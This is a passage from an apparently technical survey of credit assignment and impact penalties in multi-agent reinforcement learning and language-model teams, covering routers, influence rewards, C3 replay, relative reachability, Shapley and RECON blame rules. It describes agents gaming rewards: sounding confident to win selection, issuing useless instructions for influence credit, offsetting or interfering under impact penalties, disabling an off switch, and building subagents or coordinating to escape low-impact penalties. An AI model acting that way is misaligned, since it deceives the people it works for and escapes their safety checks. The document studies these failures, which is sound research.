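| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, agent 1's reward equals its contribution plus the amount it takes from agent 2. When both answers are right, agent 1 contributes nothing but still receives 0.8.

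Too much reward does not by itself mislead agent 1. The router in this example ignores the content of the answers, so agent 1 gets 0.8 more for a right answer than for a wrong one, just as it would under a shared reward. The reward it takes from agent 2 depends only on agent 2's answer, so agent 1 can't increase it.

Most routers read the answers, so an agent can gain by making its answer more attractive. Suppose agent 1 is right 60% of the time and agent 2 is right 90%. If agent 1 writes plainly, the router picks each agent equally often. If agent 1 writes more confidently, the router picks it 80% of the time, although its answers are no more accurate.

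| Agent 1's style | Agent 1's average payment | Agent 2's average payment | Team's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Confident | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

The confident style raises agent 1's reward by another 0.18 points and lowers the team's result by 0.09. If the agents shared a reward, agent 1 would write plainly.

Ben-Gal and Tong's Theorem 1 describes this incentive in general. Let I be the agent that the router picks, G the reward, and Uᵢ = E[1{I = i}G] agent i's average payment. The payments add up to the reward, so the team's expected result J is the sum of all the agents' average payments. Training agent i on its own payments moves its parameters θᵢ in the direction that increases Uᵢ fastest, while the team needs the direction that increases J fastest. The bias is the difference between the two:

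$$b_i=\nabla_{\theta_i}U_i-\nabla_{\theta_i}J=-\nabla_{\theta_i}\sum_{j\neq i}U_j.$$

The bias equals the return the agent takes from its competitors. In the example, agent 1 takes 0.27 points from agent 2 by using a confident style, so agent 1 gains 0.18 even though the team loses 0.09.

An equivalent formula shows when the bias vanishes:

$$b_i=-\mathbb E\bigl[\Psi_i\,(d_i-\bar d_i)\bigr].$$

Here dᵢ is the competitors' expected return given agent i's answer, d̄ᵢ is their expected return before that answer is known, and Ψᵢ is the score, the direction that makes the answer more likely. The bias is zero exactly when dᵢ − d̄ᵢ is uncorrelated with every component of the score. This holds if agent i's answer carries no information about its competitors' return, for example because the competitors are always wrong. It also holds if the other agents' chances of selection don't depend on agent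 i's answer.

A router that always recognised right answers would remove the reward for sounding confident, but agents could still gain by duplicating each other's work. Suppose agent 2 always gets the easy half of the questions right and the hard half wrong. Agent 1 can learn to answer either 60% of the easy questions or 25% of the hard ones. If the router breaks ties at random, agent 1 earns 0.3 points per easy question if it learns the easy ones, or 0.25 per hard question if it learns the hard ones. It therefore earns more by learning the easy questions, where it adds nothing to the team's result.

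The bias is proved, but the experimental evidence for its effects is limited. Ben-Gal and Tong calculated exact gradients for eight small routed systems, and in all eight, winner-take-all training produced a worse result than training with a shared reward. With language models working on school mathematics, they predicted a measurable bias but could not distinguish it from zero. In their training runs with nine agents, the router picked at random, which removes the bias. None of these experiments shows a language model learning to win selection at its team's expense.

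A designer might still choose winner-take-all because it is less noisy. In the mathematics experiments, its updates had about 0.6 times the noise of updates under a shared reward. If the router ignores the answers, this reduction in noise introduces no bias.

### Paying for changes in teammates' behaviour

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting what other agents do. After agent k acts, the method asks how agent j would have behaved if k had done something else. It averages j's behaviour over the actions k could have taken and compares this average with how j behaves given k's real action:

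$$c_k=\sum_{j\ne k}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Bigl[p(a_j\mid a_k,s_j)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{\tilde a_k}p(a_j\mid\tilde a_k,s_j)\,p(\tilde a_k\mid s_j)\Bigr].$$

Here sⱼ is what agent j observes, and D_KL is the KL divergence. For example, suppose k is equally likely to go left or right, and j follows it 90% of the time. On average j goes each way half the time, so k's influence is 0.53 bits whichever way it goes. If j ignored k, the influence would be zero. Averaged over many steps, the influence equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Agent k's total reward is a weighted sum of its influence and its task reward.

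Jaques and colleagues tested the method on two games in which five agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent cleans a river, and an agent can't collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so agents that pick too fast ruin the orchard. Each agent earns a point per apple, so it has an incentive to let others do the cleaning or hold back from picking.

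The researchers compared three versions. The first, basic version calculates influence from the other agents' real policies. The second rewards only the influence of messages. In the third, each agent learns to predict its teammates and estimates its own influence. The table gives the group's final total reward.

| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary individual rewards | 89 | 485 |
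| Inequity aversion, an earlier method | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with learned predictions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat ordinary training in both games, but none beat the earlier method in both. The earlier method penalises unequal rewards, so agents must see each other's rewards, whereas the influence reward only requires them to see each other's actions. For Harvest, the researchers left out runs in which an agent never learned to collect apples, because the group's total rises when there is one fewer picker.

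In one Cleanup run, the influence reward led an agent to signal by moving only when it was going after an apple. Teammates that couldn't see the apples could tell from its movements whether any had grown, and they changed their plans accordingly.

In a simpler test, one agent was in a closed box while another could either open the box or eat apples. With ordinary rewards, the free agent never opened the box after training had settled. With the influence reward, it opened the box in 88% of runs. This helped the trapped agent, but the reward formula doesn't include whether the other agent benefits. An agent that could shut a teammate in might also earn the influence reward by doing so.

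### Influence without a contribution

Suppose agent B must work on one of two files and always follows A's instruction. In most cases one file is worth 10 points and the other 4, so choosing at random earns 7 points on average. A's influence depends on how much its instructions vary, given what B can see.

| Situation | A's influence | Team's result | Result if B chooses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
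| The better file varies, only A knows which it is, and A names it | 1 bit | 10 | 7 |
| Both files are worth 10, and A names one at random | 1 bit | 10 | 10 |
| B can see which file is better, but A names one at random | 1 bit | 7 | 10 |
| The same file is always better, only A knows this, and A always names it | 0 bits | 10 | 7 |

An influence of 1 bit occurs with contributions of 3, 0 and −3 points. In the last row, A contributes 3 points but its measured influence is 0 bits. Because A always gives the same instruction, the method has no alternative to compare it with.

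Adding the team's result to A's reward reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the third row, suppose A receives the team's result plus β points for each bit of influence, and names the worse file with probability ε. Its average reward is

$$10-6\varepsilon+\beta\,h(\varepsilon),\qquad h(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon),$$

which is highest when

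$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{1+2^{6/\beta}}.$$

A does best by naming the wrong file 1.5% of the time if β is 1, and 20% of the time if β is 3. Any positive weight on influence rewards some wrong instructions, because a rare wrong instruction gains A more reward through influence than it loses through worse results.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others in uncooperative ways. They argue that messages avoid this problem because the listener learns only from its own task reward, so it will ignore messages that don't help it. Consistent with this, agents that were more open to influence through messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. In Cleanup, the best results came from training the messages on influence alone.

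The argument rules out some harmful influence but not useless influence. If B kept learning, it would stop following A's random instructions in the third row, but it would lose nothing by following them in the second. The researchers note that the argument may not hold for agents that meet only once, because an unreliable speaker then has no future influence to lose. The argument is also weaker for language models if a prompt tells one agent to follow another's plan and training does not teach the first agent when to refuse.

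Rewarding influence can also encourage an agent to stay close to others. In the version with learned predictions, an agent is rewarded only for influencing agents it can see, and Jaques and colleagues accept that this could encourage agents to stay together. They also cite earlier work in which game characters maximised a related measure of influence over a player's future and tended simply to stay near the player.

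### Crediting agents for their teammates' certainty

Intended Cooperation Value also measures an agent's effect on its teammates, but it can be negative. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) introduces it as a way to explain agents' behaviour after training, when there may be no record of rewards.

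Selmonaj and colleagues illustrate the idea with two players who must both reach a star. One can step on a key that opens a lock and gives the other a shorter route. The second player gains an option and also becomes more certain about where to go. If the key opened different locks, the second player could go to more places, but none of them would be useful. The researchers conclude that extra options aren't always a benefit and that a teammate's certainty may be a better sign of help.

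They measure agent j's certainty in state s as

$$\log|\mathcal A_j|-H(A_j\mid s),$$

where |𝒜ⱼ| is the number of actions available to j and H is the entropy of its choice. With two equally likely actions, the certainty is zero, and it rises to 1 bit if j is sure to pick one of them. The method processes the agents' actions one at a time and credits each agent with the change in certainty among the agents whose actions come later. It then averages over the possible orders, much as the Shapley value does. A separate version measures whether agents would make similar choices in each other's positions.

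The first player gets credit for opening the lock even if the second has already chosen another route, which is why the name refers to intended cooperation. This credit can help show what an agent was trying to do, but it doesn't measure what the agent achieved.

An agent can also make a teammate more certain of a worse choice. Suppose B would have chosen between a 10-point file and a 4-point file at random, and A convinces it to choose the 4-point file. B's certainty rises by 1 bit, while the expected result falls from 7 to 4. If a designer used certainty as a training reward, agents might learn to make their teammates confident in wrong choices as well as right ones. This is a prediction, since Selmonaj and colleagues used the measure only to analyse agents that had already been trained.

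Selmonaj and colleagues conclude from their experiments that a rise in an agent's certainty about what to do can reflect either a positive or a negative contribution. In a game where three agents have to surround the same apple, the agents' certainty and their estimated chances of success moved roughly together. In a chasing game, approaching predators made the prey more certain but lowered the estimated value of its position. The prey probably became certain that it should flee.

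### Running the team again with a different message

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, measure how a message changes the team's final result. Their method, C3, returns to the point where an agent wrote a message and samples several messages it could have written instead. It gives each one to the rest of the team and lets the run continue to the end, usually several times. If message j has an average result of Q̂ⱼ over cⱼ continuations, its credit is

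$$\hat A_j=\hat Q_j-\frac{\sum_{k\neq j}c_k\hat Q_k}{\sum_{k\neq j}c_k}.$$

For example, if one plan leads to a right answer in three of four continuations and the only alternative does so in one of four, their credits are 0.5 and −0.5. A message that changes everything the other agents write but leaves the success rate the same has an expected credit of zero. The baseline excludes the message's own results, so those results can't raise it.

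The replay gives unbiased credit only if the system can restore everything that affects the rest of the run, or redraw it from the right distribution. Restoring it is straightforward when agents read only a recorded conversation, but fails if an earlier action changed something outside the record, such as an external database that the replay doesn't reset.

Because C3 records both the answers and their success rates, Chen and colleagues could compare influence with value. They tested a team of three language-model agents on 150 mathematics problems. For each problem, they sampled four plans from the first agent, continued each plan four times, and measured how much knowing the plan helped predict the team's final answer.

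On 23 of the 75 problems where this influence was highest, all four plans had the same estimated success rate. On 22 of those, deleting the plan did not change the estimated success rate either. On almost all of these problems, the team had either succeeded every time or failed every time. Since its answers varied, it had presumably failed most of them in different ways.

On the other 52 problems, the plan raised the success rate by an average of only 2 percentage points, and on at least a quarter of them the team appeared to do better without it. Some of this variation is noise, because each estimate uses few runs. The experiment still shows that influence can be a poor measure of contribution in a team of language models. It doesn't show that agents would exploit the difference, because these agents weren't rewarded for influence. The same uncertainty applies to the reward Zhang and colleagues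 used to discourage lazy agents, which measures an effect on the next message.

C3's estimates were fairly accurate in a team of two, where a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor solves the problem. With four continuations per message, its ranking of alternative plans correlated at 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 new continuations. Two such reference rankings correlated at 0.73 with each other. A neural network trained on the same kind of data to predict each plan's value reached only 0.29.

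Early messages in long chains are much harder to rank. Chen and colleagues split each message's continuations into two halves and checked whether the two halves gave the same ranking of the alternatives. For the opening message, the average correlation between the halves was 0.64 in the team of two, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten, mainly because the alternatives differed less in value in the longer chains. In the chain of ten, the first agent only restates the problem, so its choice of message makes little difference.

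Chen and colleagues also trained the team of two with C3. With messages limited to 512 tokens, the team scored 82.8% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score. MAPPO, which uses a learned value estimate, scored 69.3%.

Part of this gain may come from learning to write shorter solutions. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team already scored 88.5%. Training under that limit raised the score to 89.5% with C3, 88.9% with MAPPO, and 89.0% with MAGRPO before its training broke down. C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO in this setting because it reuses everything written before the message it is testing.

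## Penalties for counterfactual impact when several agents share the blame

Designers can also use counterfactuals to discourage harm, by reducing an agent's reward according to how far it moves the world from a baseline. They hope this impact penalty will prevent side effects nobody thought to list, such as a robot breaking a vase in its way. Researchers developed much of the theory between 2017 and 2023, usually for a single agent. With several agents, the penalties for one piece of damage can add up to more than the damage, or to zero.

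### The penalty and its baselines

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the utility u − μR, where u measures success at its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ is a weight. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, apply the same idea at every step of a task. The agent receives

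$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

where r is the task reward, d is the distance between the real state s and the baseline state s′, and β is the weight. With a suitable weight, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette but won't break a vase to save a few steps.

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines. The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began. Inaction from the start is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything. The one-step baseline, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency* (2019), is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing on the latest step only.

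The designer also has to choose a distance. A simple choice is to check whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, but then breaking one vase is as bad as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, averages over all possible states:

$$d(c;b)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max\{0,\ R(b,k)-R(c,k)\}.$$

Here c is the current state, b is the baseline state, n is the number of possible states, and R(x, k) measures how easily the agent can reach state k from state x. In the simplest version, R(x, k) is 1 if the agent can reach k and 0 if it can't. If there are 100 states, all reachable from the baseline, and half of them include an intact vase, then after breaking the vase the agent can no longer reach 50 states, and the distance is 0.5.

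Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalises changes in how well it could pursue them. Its reward is

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\lvert Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise, an agent could disable its off switch without paying for it, since staying on makes most goals easier.

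### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal. It can get there just as quickly without touching the sushi. In another, a belt carries a vase towards a drop, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour and 0 means the behaviour the test was looking for. These are the results with relative reachability, in the version that also counts how long it takes to reach each state:

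| Baseline | Sushi test | Vase test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away (0) | Keeps the vase safe |
| Inaction from the start | Leaves the sushi alone | Puts the vase back on the belt (0) |
| Inaction for one step | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe |

The agent takes the sushi to stop a person from eating it, which would permanently change the starting state. This behavior is called interference. In the vase test, the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as an impact, and the agent is penalized for it on every remaining step. The agent avoids this by collecting its 50 points and then putting the vase back so that it breaks, which is called offsetting. The one-step baseline compares each action with the alternative only when the agent takes it, so there is nothing to offset later.

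Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 and 0.98 in these two tests, so the problems came from penalties with badly chosen baselines. A penalty did help in a third test, where an agent had to push a box out of its way. Without a penalty, the agent took the shorter path, pushed the box into a corner from which it could not be moved, and scored 0. With a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty, the agent pushed the box aside and scored close to 1 under all three baselines.

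Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in their own five tests. With a starting-state baseline, their agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person. With a baseline of inaction from the start, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. Their preferred version, which uses the one-step baseline and looks ahead, passed all five tests.

### Delayed effects and doing nothing

A one-step comparison misses delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, very little has changed one step later, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase. The usual fix is to compare the projected future if the agent acts with the projected future if it doesn't, assuming it does nothing from then on in either case.

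The repair, a one-step baseline, removes the incentive for good offsetting as well as bad. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which will let the wind knock over a vase inside. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Closing the door again would save the vase but wouldn't reduce the penalty.

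Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. If an agent driving a car stops acting, the car crashes, so an agent with a one-step baseline gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the same general form, subtracting a weighted harm rate from the outcome, but lets the designer choose a reference action or take one from an existing policy. For a car, the reference could be what a careful driver would do. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the one-step baseline, to avoid penalizing an agent repeatedly for one action.

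Finally, a large penalty can make doing nothing the agent's best choice. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal earns 1 point but ends the episode, which makes every extra goal unattainable. The agent nets 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty's weight, so it never finishes when λ is above 1. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that if designers start with a large weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. *RLVP* (2026) reports training experiments in which a penalty with no reward for the outcome drove task success to zero in every run.

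### Two agents and one vase

Harm with more than one cause may be common in teams of language models. *AUDITA* (2026) planted faults in a pipeline that answers school mathematics problems and looked for the causes of the resulting failures. The agent that solved the problem and the agent that combined the answers were both responsible in 56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41 incidents in three sets of runs, although joint causes had been expected to be rare. Other pipelines may differ, but a penalty designed for a single culprit would have been wrong for nearly all of these failures.

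Suppose a vase is worth 12 points and agents A and B can each take a shortcut by pushing past it. A pushes on the first step and B on the second. The table shows each agent's penalty, with A's first, if the penalty equals the value lost and each agent would push regardless of what the other did.

| Baseline or rule | Either push breaks the vase | Only both pushes break it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 12, 12 | 12, 12 |
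| Inaction from the start | 0, 0 | 12, 12 |
| One step, without looking ahead | 12, 0 | 0, 12 |
| One step, looking ahead to the other's push | 0, 0 | 12, 12 |
| Shapley shares | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |

With the starting-state baseline, B would receive a penalty of 12 even if A broke the vase alone, so B has a reason to stop A. That is desirable here, but the same incentive makes an agent take away a person's sushi to keep them from eating it.

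When the baseline is inaction from the start, two agents that each break the vase receive no penalty. If each agent gains 2 points from its shortcut, the team's total is 4 − 12 = −8 after subtracting the loss of the vase. Neither agent could save the vase by stopping alone, so both pushing is an equilibrium, though neither pushing is also one. Under Shapley shares, each agent would be penalized 6 points for a gain of 2, so both would rather stop.

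When the vase breaks only if both agents push, each agent's counterfactual penalty is the full 12 points of damage. These penalties give the agents the right incentive, even though they total 24 points, twice the damage. Suppose each shortcut saves 7 points. The team does best if exactly one agent pushes, and a penalty of 12 deters the other from pushing too. Shapley shares penalize each agent only 6 points, so both push, and the team nets 14 − 12 = 2 points instead of 7.

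A one-step baseline that doesn't look ahead is order-based credit with the sign reversed, and its effects on timing are reversed too. If both pushes are needed to break the vase, the first carries no penalty, so agents rush to push first. A might hurry to save 2 points and leave B unable to take a shortcut worth 7. If either push is enough, B can wait until A has broken the vase and then push without a penalty.

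B's unpenalised push does no further harm, but the same baseline gives B no reason to prevent the harm while B still can. If A has only put the vase on a conveyor belt, B receives no penalty for leaving it there and, if the comparison is projected forward, only a very small one for smashing it a moment early. Attainable utility preservation would even penalise B for rescuing the vase, because the rescue changes what B can do compared with a future in which the vase breaks.

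Armstrong and Levinstein describe a way to use this blind spot on purpose. A laser can deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, but it needs two coordinates to aim. One AI, Alice, supplies the first coordinate, and its penalty covers only worlds in which the other AI, Bob, is off. Bob supplies the second, and its penalty covers only worlds in which Alice is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI can give the right coordinate and still count as having a low impact. The plan fails if the AIs can tell that they are both on.

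The same paper warns that a series of low-impact AIs could accidentally have a large impact together. It suggests making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, which Armstrong and Levinstein call a patch and not a proof that no other problems remain. An agent might also create the second agent itself. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, explain that a penalty on the agent's own gains in ability doesn't cover what a subagent can do, so the agent can build a more capable subagent and leave its own score almost unchanged. Penalties on lost ability are harder to escape this way.

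### Ten people release the same model

In an example from Nuño Sempere's essay on Shapley values, ten people each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it for free. The first release does all the damage, which he sets at 10 million units. If any one person had held back, the other nine would still have released it, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. The Shapley value assigns each person 1 million units of damage.

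The two rules create different incentives. Suppose each of the ten people gains 100,000 units by releasing the model. Under a counterfactual penalty, it is an equilibrium for all ten to release it, and together they gain 1 million units while doing 10 million units of damage. Under Shapley shares, each would lose 1 million units to gain 100,000, so they would not release it.

A one-step baseline penalizes the first person 10 million units and the other nine nothing. Everyone would then prefer somebody else to go first, but this protects the public only until somebody does. The ten could also avoid the penalty by agreeing to release their copies simultaneously, since each one's penalty would then be zero. Treating them as one group prevents this.

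Shapley shares have the opposite fault. Suppose nine people have already released the model and can't take it back. A tenth release would do no further damage, but the tenth person would still receive a 1-million-unit share of the penalty. If that person had a good use for the release worth 500,000 units, the penalty would deter the release without preventing any damage.

### More blame for doing better

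*Who is Responsible?* (2024) also uses Shapley shares to divide responsibility for a safety violation among vehicles. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of two cars that crash because neither brakes. If either could have prevented the crash by braking, a counterfactual rule assigns full blame to each car, while a Shapley rule assigns half to each.

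*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows that no blame rule can have four desirable properties at once (Proposition 3). The agents' blame should add up to the team's shortfall, which is the gap between its best possible result and its actual one. The rule should also have the Shapley value's symmetry and null-player properties. Finally, an agent should never receive more blame for changing its behaviour in a way that improves the result.

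A small example shows how Shapley blame fails the last criterion. Agent A can choose a joint plan, which earns 12 points if agent B helps and nothing otherwise, or a solo plan, which earns 3 points whatever B does. B stays idle.

| A's choice | Team's result | Shortfall | A's Shapley blame | A's marginal blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint plan | 0 | 12 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Solo plan | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |

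Marginal blame is how much A alone could have improved the result. Switching to the solo plan earns the team 3 points but triples A's Shapley blame. Under the joint plan, B could have closed the whole gap by helping, so B gets most of the blame. Under the solo plan, both agents would have to change to close the 9-point gap, so they split the blame equally. An agent that only minimised its Shapley blame would therefore stay with the joint plan even if its partner never helped.

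In a simulation by Triantafyllou and colleagues, one agent could override another's moves for a fee. The overriding agent received the least marginal blame when it acted on an accurate model of its partner, but its Shapley blame was lower when the model was wrong.

Marginal blame did badly in the other simulation, in which four agents all made the wrong choice. When any one agent could have fixed the problem alone, each received blame for the whole shortfall, so the total blame was four times too large. No agent received any blame when at least two had to change their choices to fix it.

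The paper's compromise, average participation, takes the improvement each possible group could have made, splits it equally among the group's pivotal members, and averages the shares over all groups. An agent is pivotal if it could improve the result of at least one group. In the example above, A's blame would fall from 3 to 1.5 when it switched to the solo plan. The rule never assigns more blame than the shortfall, but it leaves part of the shortfall unassigned, and that part is larger when many agents have to change together.

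### RECON

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) develops a blame rule for changing how robots behave. The robots do little or no harm alone but can cause side effects together. For example, several warehouse robots carrying large shelves through one narrow corridor can block it for human workers.

Each robot first plans the best way to do its own task. A central monitor, which has a definition of side effects, then calculates a joint penalty for the combined plans. An algorithm called RECON divides this penalty among the robots, and they plan again, giving the penalty lower priority than the task.

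To divide the penalty, RECON looks at each robot's counterfactual neighbours. These are reachable situations that differ only in features that matter to the side effect and that this robot controls, such as the size of its shelf. Changing irrelevant features could blame the wrong robot. If R(s) is the joint penalty in situation s and R* is the largest penalty possible, RECON calculates

$$b_i=\tfrac12\Bigl(R^*+\varepsilon+R(s)-\min_{s'}R(s')\Bigr),\qquad B_i=\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R(s).$$

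The minimum is over robot i's neighbours, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A robot that could have reduced the penalty by more gets more blame, and the blame always adds up to the joint penalty. In the vase example, where the largest possible penalty is 12, A and B would each receive a penalty of 6 whether one push is enough or both are needed, the same as under Shapley shares.

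Shapley and RECON treat bystanders differently. Suppose two robots block a corridor, either could have cleared it, and a third could not have helped. With a joint penalty of 12, which is also the largest possible, the Shapley shares are 6, 6 and 0, but RECON assigns 4.8, 4.8 and 2.4. The R* term gives every robot some blame, and no robot can have more than about twice a bystander's share. If there were 23 bystanders, they would together receive 85% of the blame. The two robots at fault would still rank first, which limits the damage when only the most blamed robots change their plans.

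Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings: underwater robots that can harm coral while carrying chemical samples, kitchen robots that should keep food away from garbage bins, and the warehouse. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so an eleventh robot in a corridor adds little to the penalty for ten. If the penalty is log(N + 1) for N robots, the marginal contributions of 11 robots add up to only 39% of the total, while RECON assigns the full penalty.

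When half the robots changed their plans, RECON and two versions of it that predict penalties in new situations had lower side-effect penalties than the alternatives in all three settings. The alternatives included a difference reward and the considerate reward, which combines a robot's own reward with concern for the side effects. RECON needed somewhat more computing time than the difference reward. With 100 robots, it took 4.0 minutes versus 2.9 in the underwater setting, 12.4 versus 10.0 in the warehouse and 205 versus 174 in the kitchen.

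The researchers also ran two real robots on a map where they couldn't avoid every side effect:

| Method | States with side effects |
|---|---|
| No mitigation | 40.33% |
| Difference reward | 38.86% |
| Considerate reward | 46.83% |
| RECON, with predictions for new situations | 10.33% |

The gap is large, but the test may be unfair to difference rewards. The published formula subtracts the worst penalty the robot could have caused, so a robot that does as much harm as it can receives no penalty. If the experiments used this formula, they are weak evidence against a difference reward with a sensible baseline. Rustagi and Saisubramanian left Shapley shares out of the experiments because computing them for hundreds of robots takes too long, so it is unclear which of the two rules would reduce side effects more.

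### Splitting a safety cost by influence

Blaming every agent equally can stop a team from making progress. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three robots carrying a large object past an obstacle. One needs to push sideways while the other two keep moving forward. If all three receive the same penalty when the object hits the obstacle, their corrections conflict and they get stuck.

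Their method uses a simulation to calculate how strongly each robot's action affects the safety violation over the whole run. If zᵢ is the strength of robot i's influence at one step and Δc is the increase in the team's cost, robot i pays

$$\tilde c_i=N\,\Delta c\,\frac{z_i}{\sum_j z_j},$$

where N is the number of robots. The average payment equals Δc. If nobody has any influence, they all pay the same.

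SafeDiSTL safely completed 1.6 to 5.1 times as many transport tasks as other methods for training under safety constraints. It also improved safe success in a navigation task by 11.1% and moved 50% to 68% more traffic through a simulated road network.

The formula measures the strength of a robot's influence but not its direction, so a robot pulling the object away from a wall can receive the same penalty as one pushing it towards the wall. The penalty also rises only when a violation exceeds the worst so far in the run. Once one robot has caused a serious violation, the others can cause smaller ones without adding to the penalty. A robot that could choose when to take a risk would therefore have a reason to wait until another robot had caused a serious violation.

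## Training experiments that compare shared, counterfactual and Shapley credit

If an agent can't affect its baseline, a reward for marginal contribution has the same average effect on training as a shared reward, so its only advantage is less noise. Shapley shares aren't guaranteed to have the same average effect, so they can also change what agents learn to do. Several research groups have trained teams of language models under different credit rules while keeping most of the training the same.

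### The contradiction audit

The documentation audit by He and colleagues gives the clearest contrast. Each test set has 160 passages with 20 planted contradictions, and every agent can open every passage. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, in teams of four for 40 steps, always scoring the team by the F1 score of its combined reports. They then tested teams of four and eight on 16 document sets not used in training. The report counts below are estimates from the published precision and recall.

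| Training reward | Precision, 4 agents | F1, 4 agents | Reports per run, 4 agents | Correct reports per run, 4 agents | Precision, 8 agents | F1, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 10.5% | 3.7 | 1.2 | 33.9% | 19.5% |
| Agent's own score | 12.2% | 7.7% | 9.0 | 1.1 | 9.4% | 10.2% |
| Team's score | 15.3% | 10.9% | 10.8 | 1.7 | 16.0% | 15.8% |
| Shapley credit | 58.4% | 15.9% | 3.2 | 1.8 | 49.7% | 20.1% |

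Shapley credit was the only rule that raised precision. It had little effect on the number of contradictions found, since even the best team of four agents found fewer than two of the 20. With eight agents, the team trained with Shapley credit had an F1 score only 0.6 points higher than the untrained team's.

He and colleagues explain the extra reports by working out how likely a report must be to be correct before it is worth making. With r distinct reports, h of them correct, and t contradictions to find, a further report that is correct with probability q raises the expected F1 score when

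$$\frac{2(h+q)}{r+t+1}>\frac{2h}{r+t},\qquad\text{which means}\qquad q>\frac{h}{r+t}=\frac{F_1}{2}.$$

A team with a low score can therefore raise it by making unlikely guesses. The untrained team's F1 score was 10.5%, so a report needed only about a 5% chance of being correct to improve it. Training on the team's score added about seven reports per run, roughly 6% of them correct. Precision fell by more than half, but the F1 score rose slightly.

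The threshold is even lower when each agent's reward is its own F1 score. An agent that has found no contradictions scores zero, and another false report can't lower that. Scores of zero must be common, because the four untrained agents together found only about 1.2 contradictions per run. Training with this reward more than doubled an agent's F1 score when He and colleagues tested it alone, but teams of these agents did worse than untrained teams.

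Shapley credit makes false reports costly even for an agent that has found nothing, because they lower the score of any group that contains a teammate's correct report. He and colleagues illustrate the three rules with a simpler score, in which each correct report earns a quarter of a point and each false one loses a sixteenth:

| Agent's reports | Own score | Team's score | Shapley share | Shapley share mixed with team's score |
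|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| One correct (a duplicate), one false | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Three false | −0.19 | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.36 |

The last column applies the mixing formula that He and colleagues used in training:

$$r_i=\lambda R+(1-\lambda)Nf_i,\qquad \lambda=0.25.$$

Here R is the team's score, N is the number of agents, and fᵢ is agent i's Shapley share after an adjustment for citations. The table does not include this adjustment. Multiplying by N keeps the average credit equal to R.

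The thresholds explain why rewarding agents' own scores produced more false reports than Shapley credit did, but not why rewarding the team's score also did. The threshold for a Shapley share is an average over the groups an agent could join. Smaller groups usually have lower F1 scores, so the Shapley threshold is usually below the team's. That lower threshold should have led to more reports under Shapley credit than under the team's score, but Shapley credit produced far fewer.

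Noise is a more likely explanation. Under the team's score, one agent's false report lowers the reward of all four, while Shapley credit assigns most of the loss to the agent that caused it.

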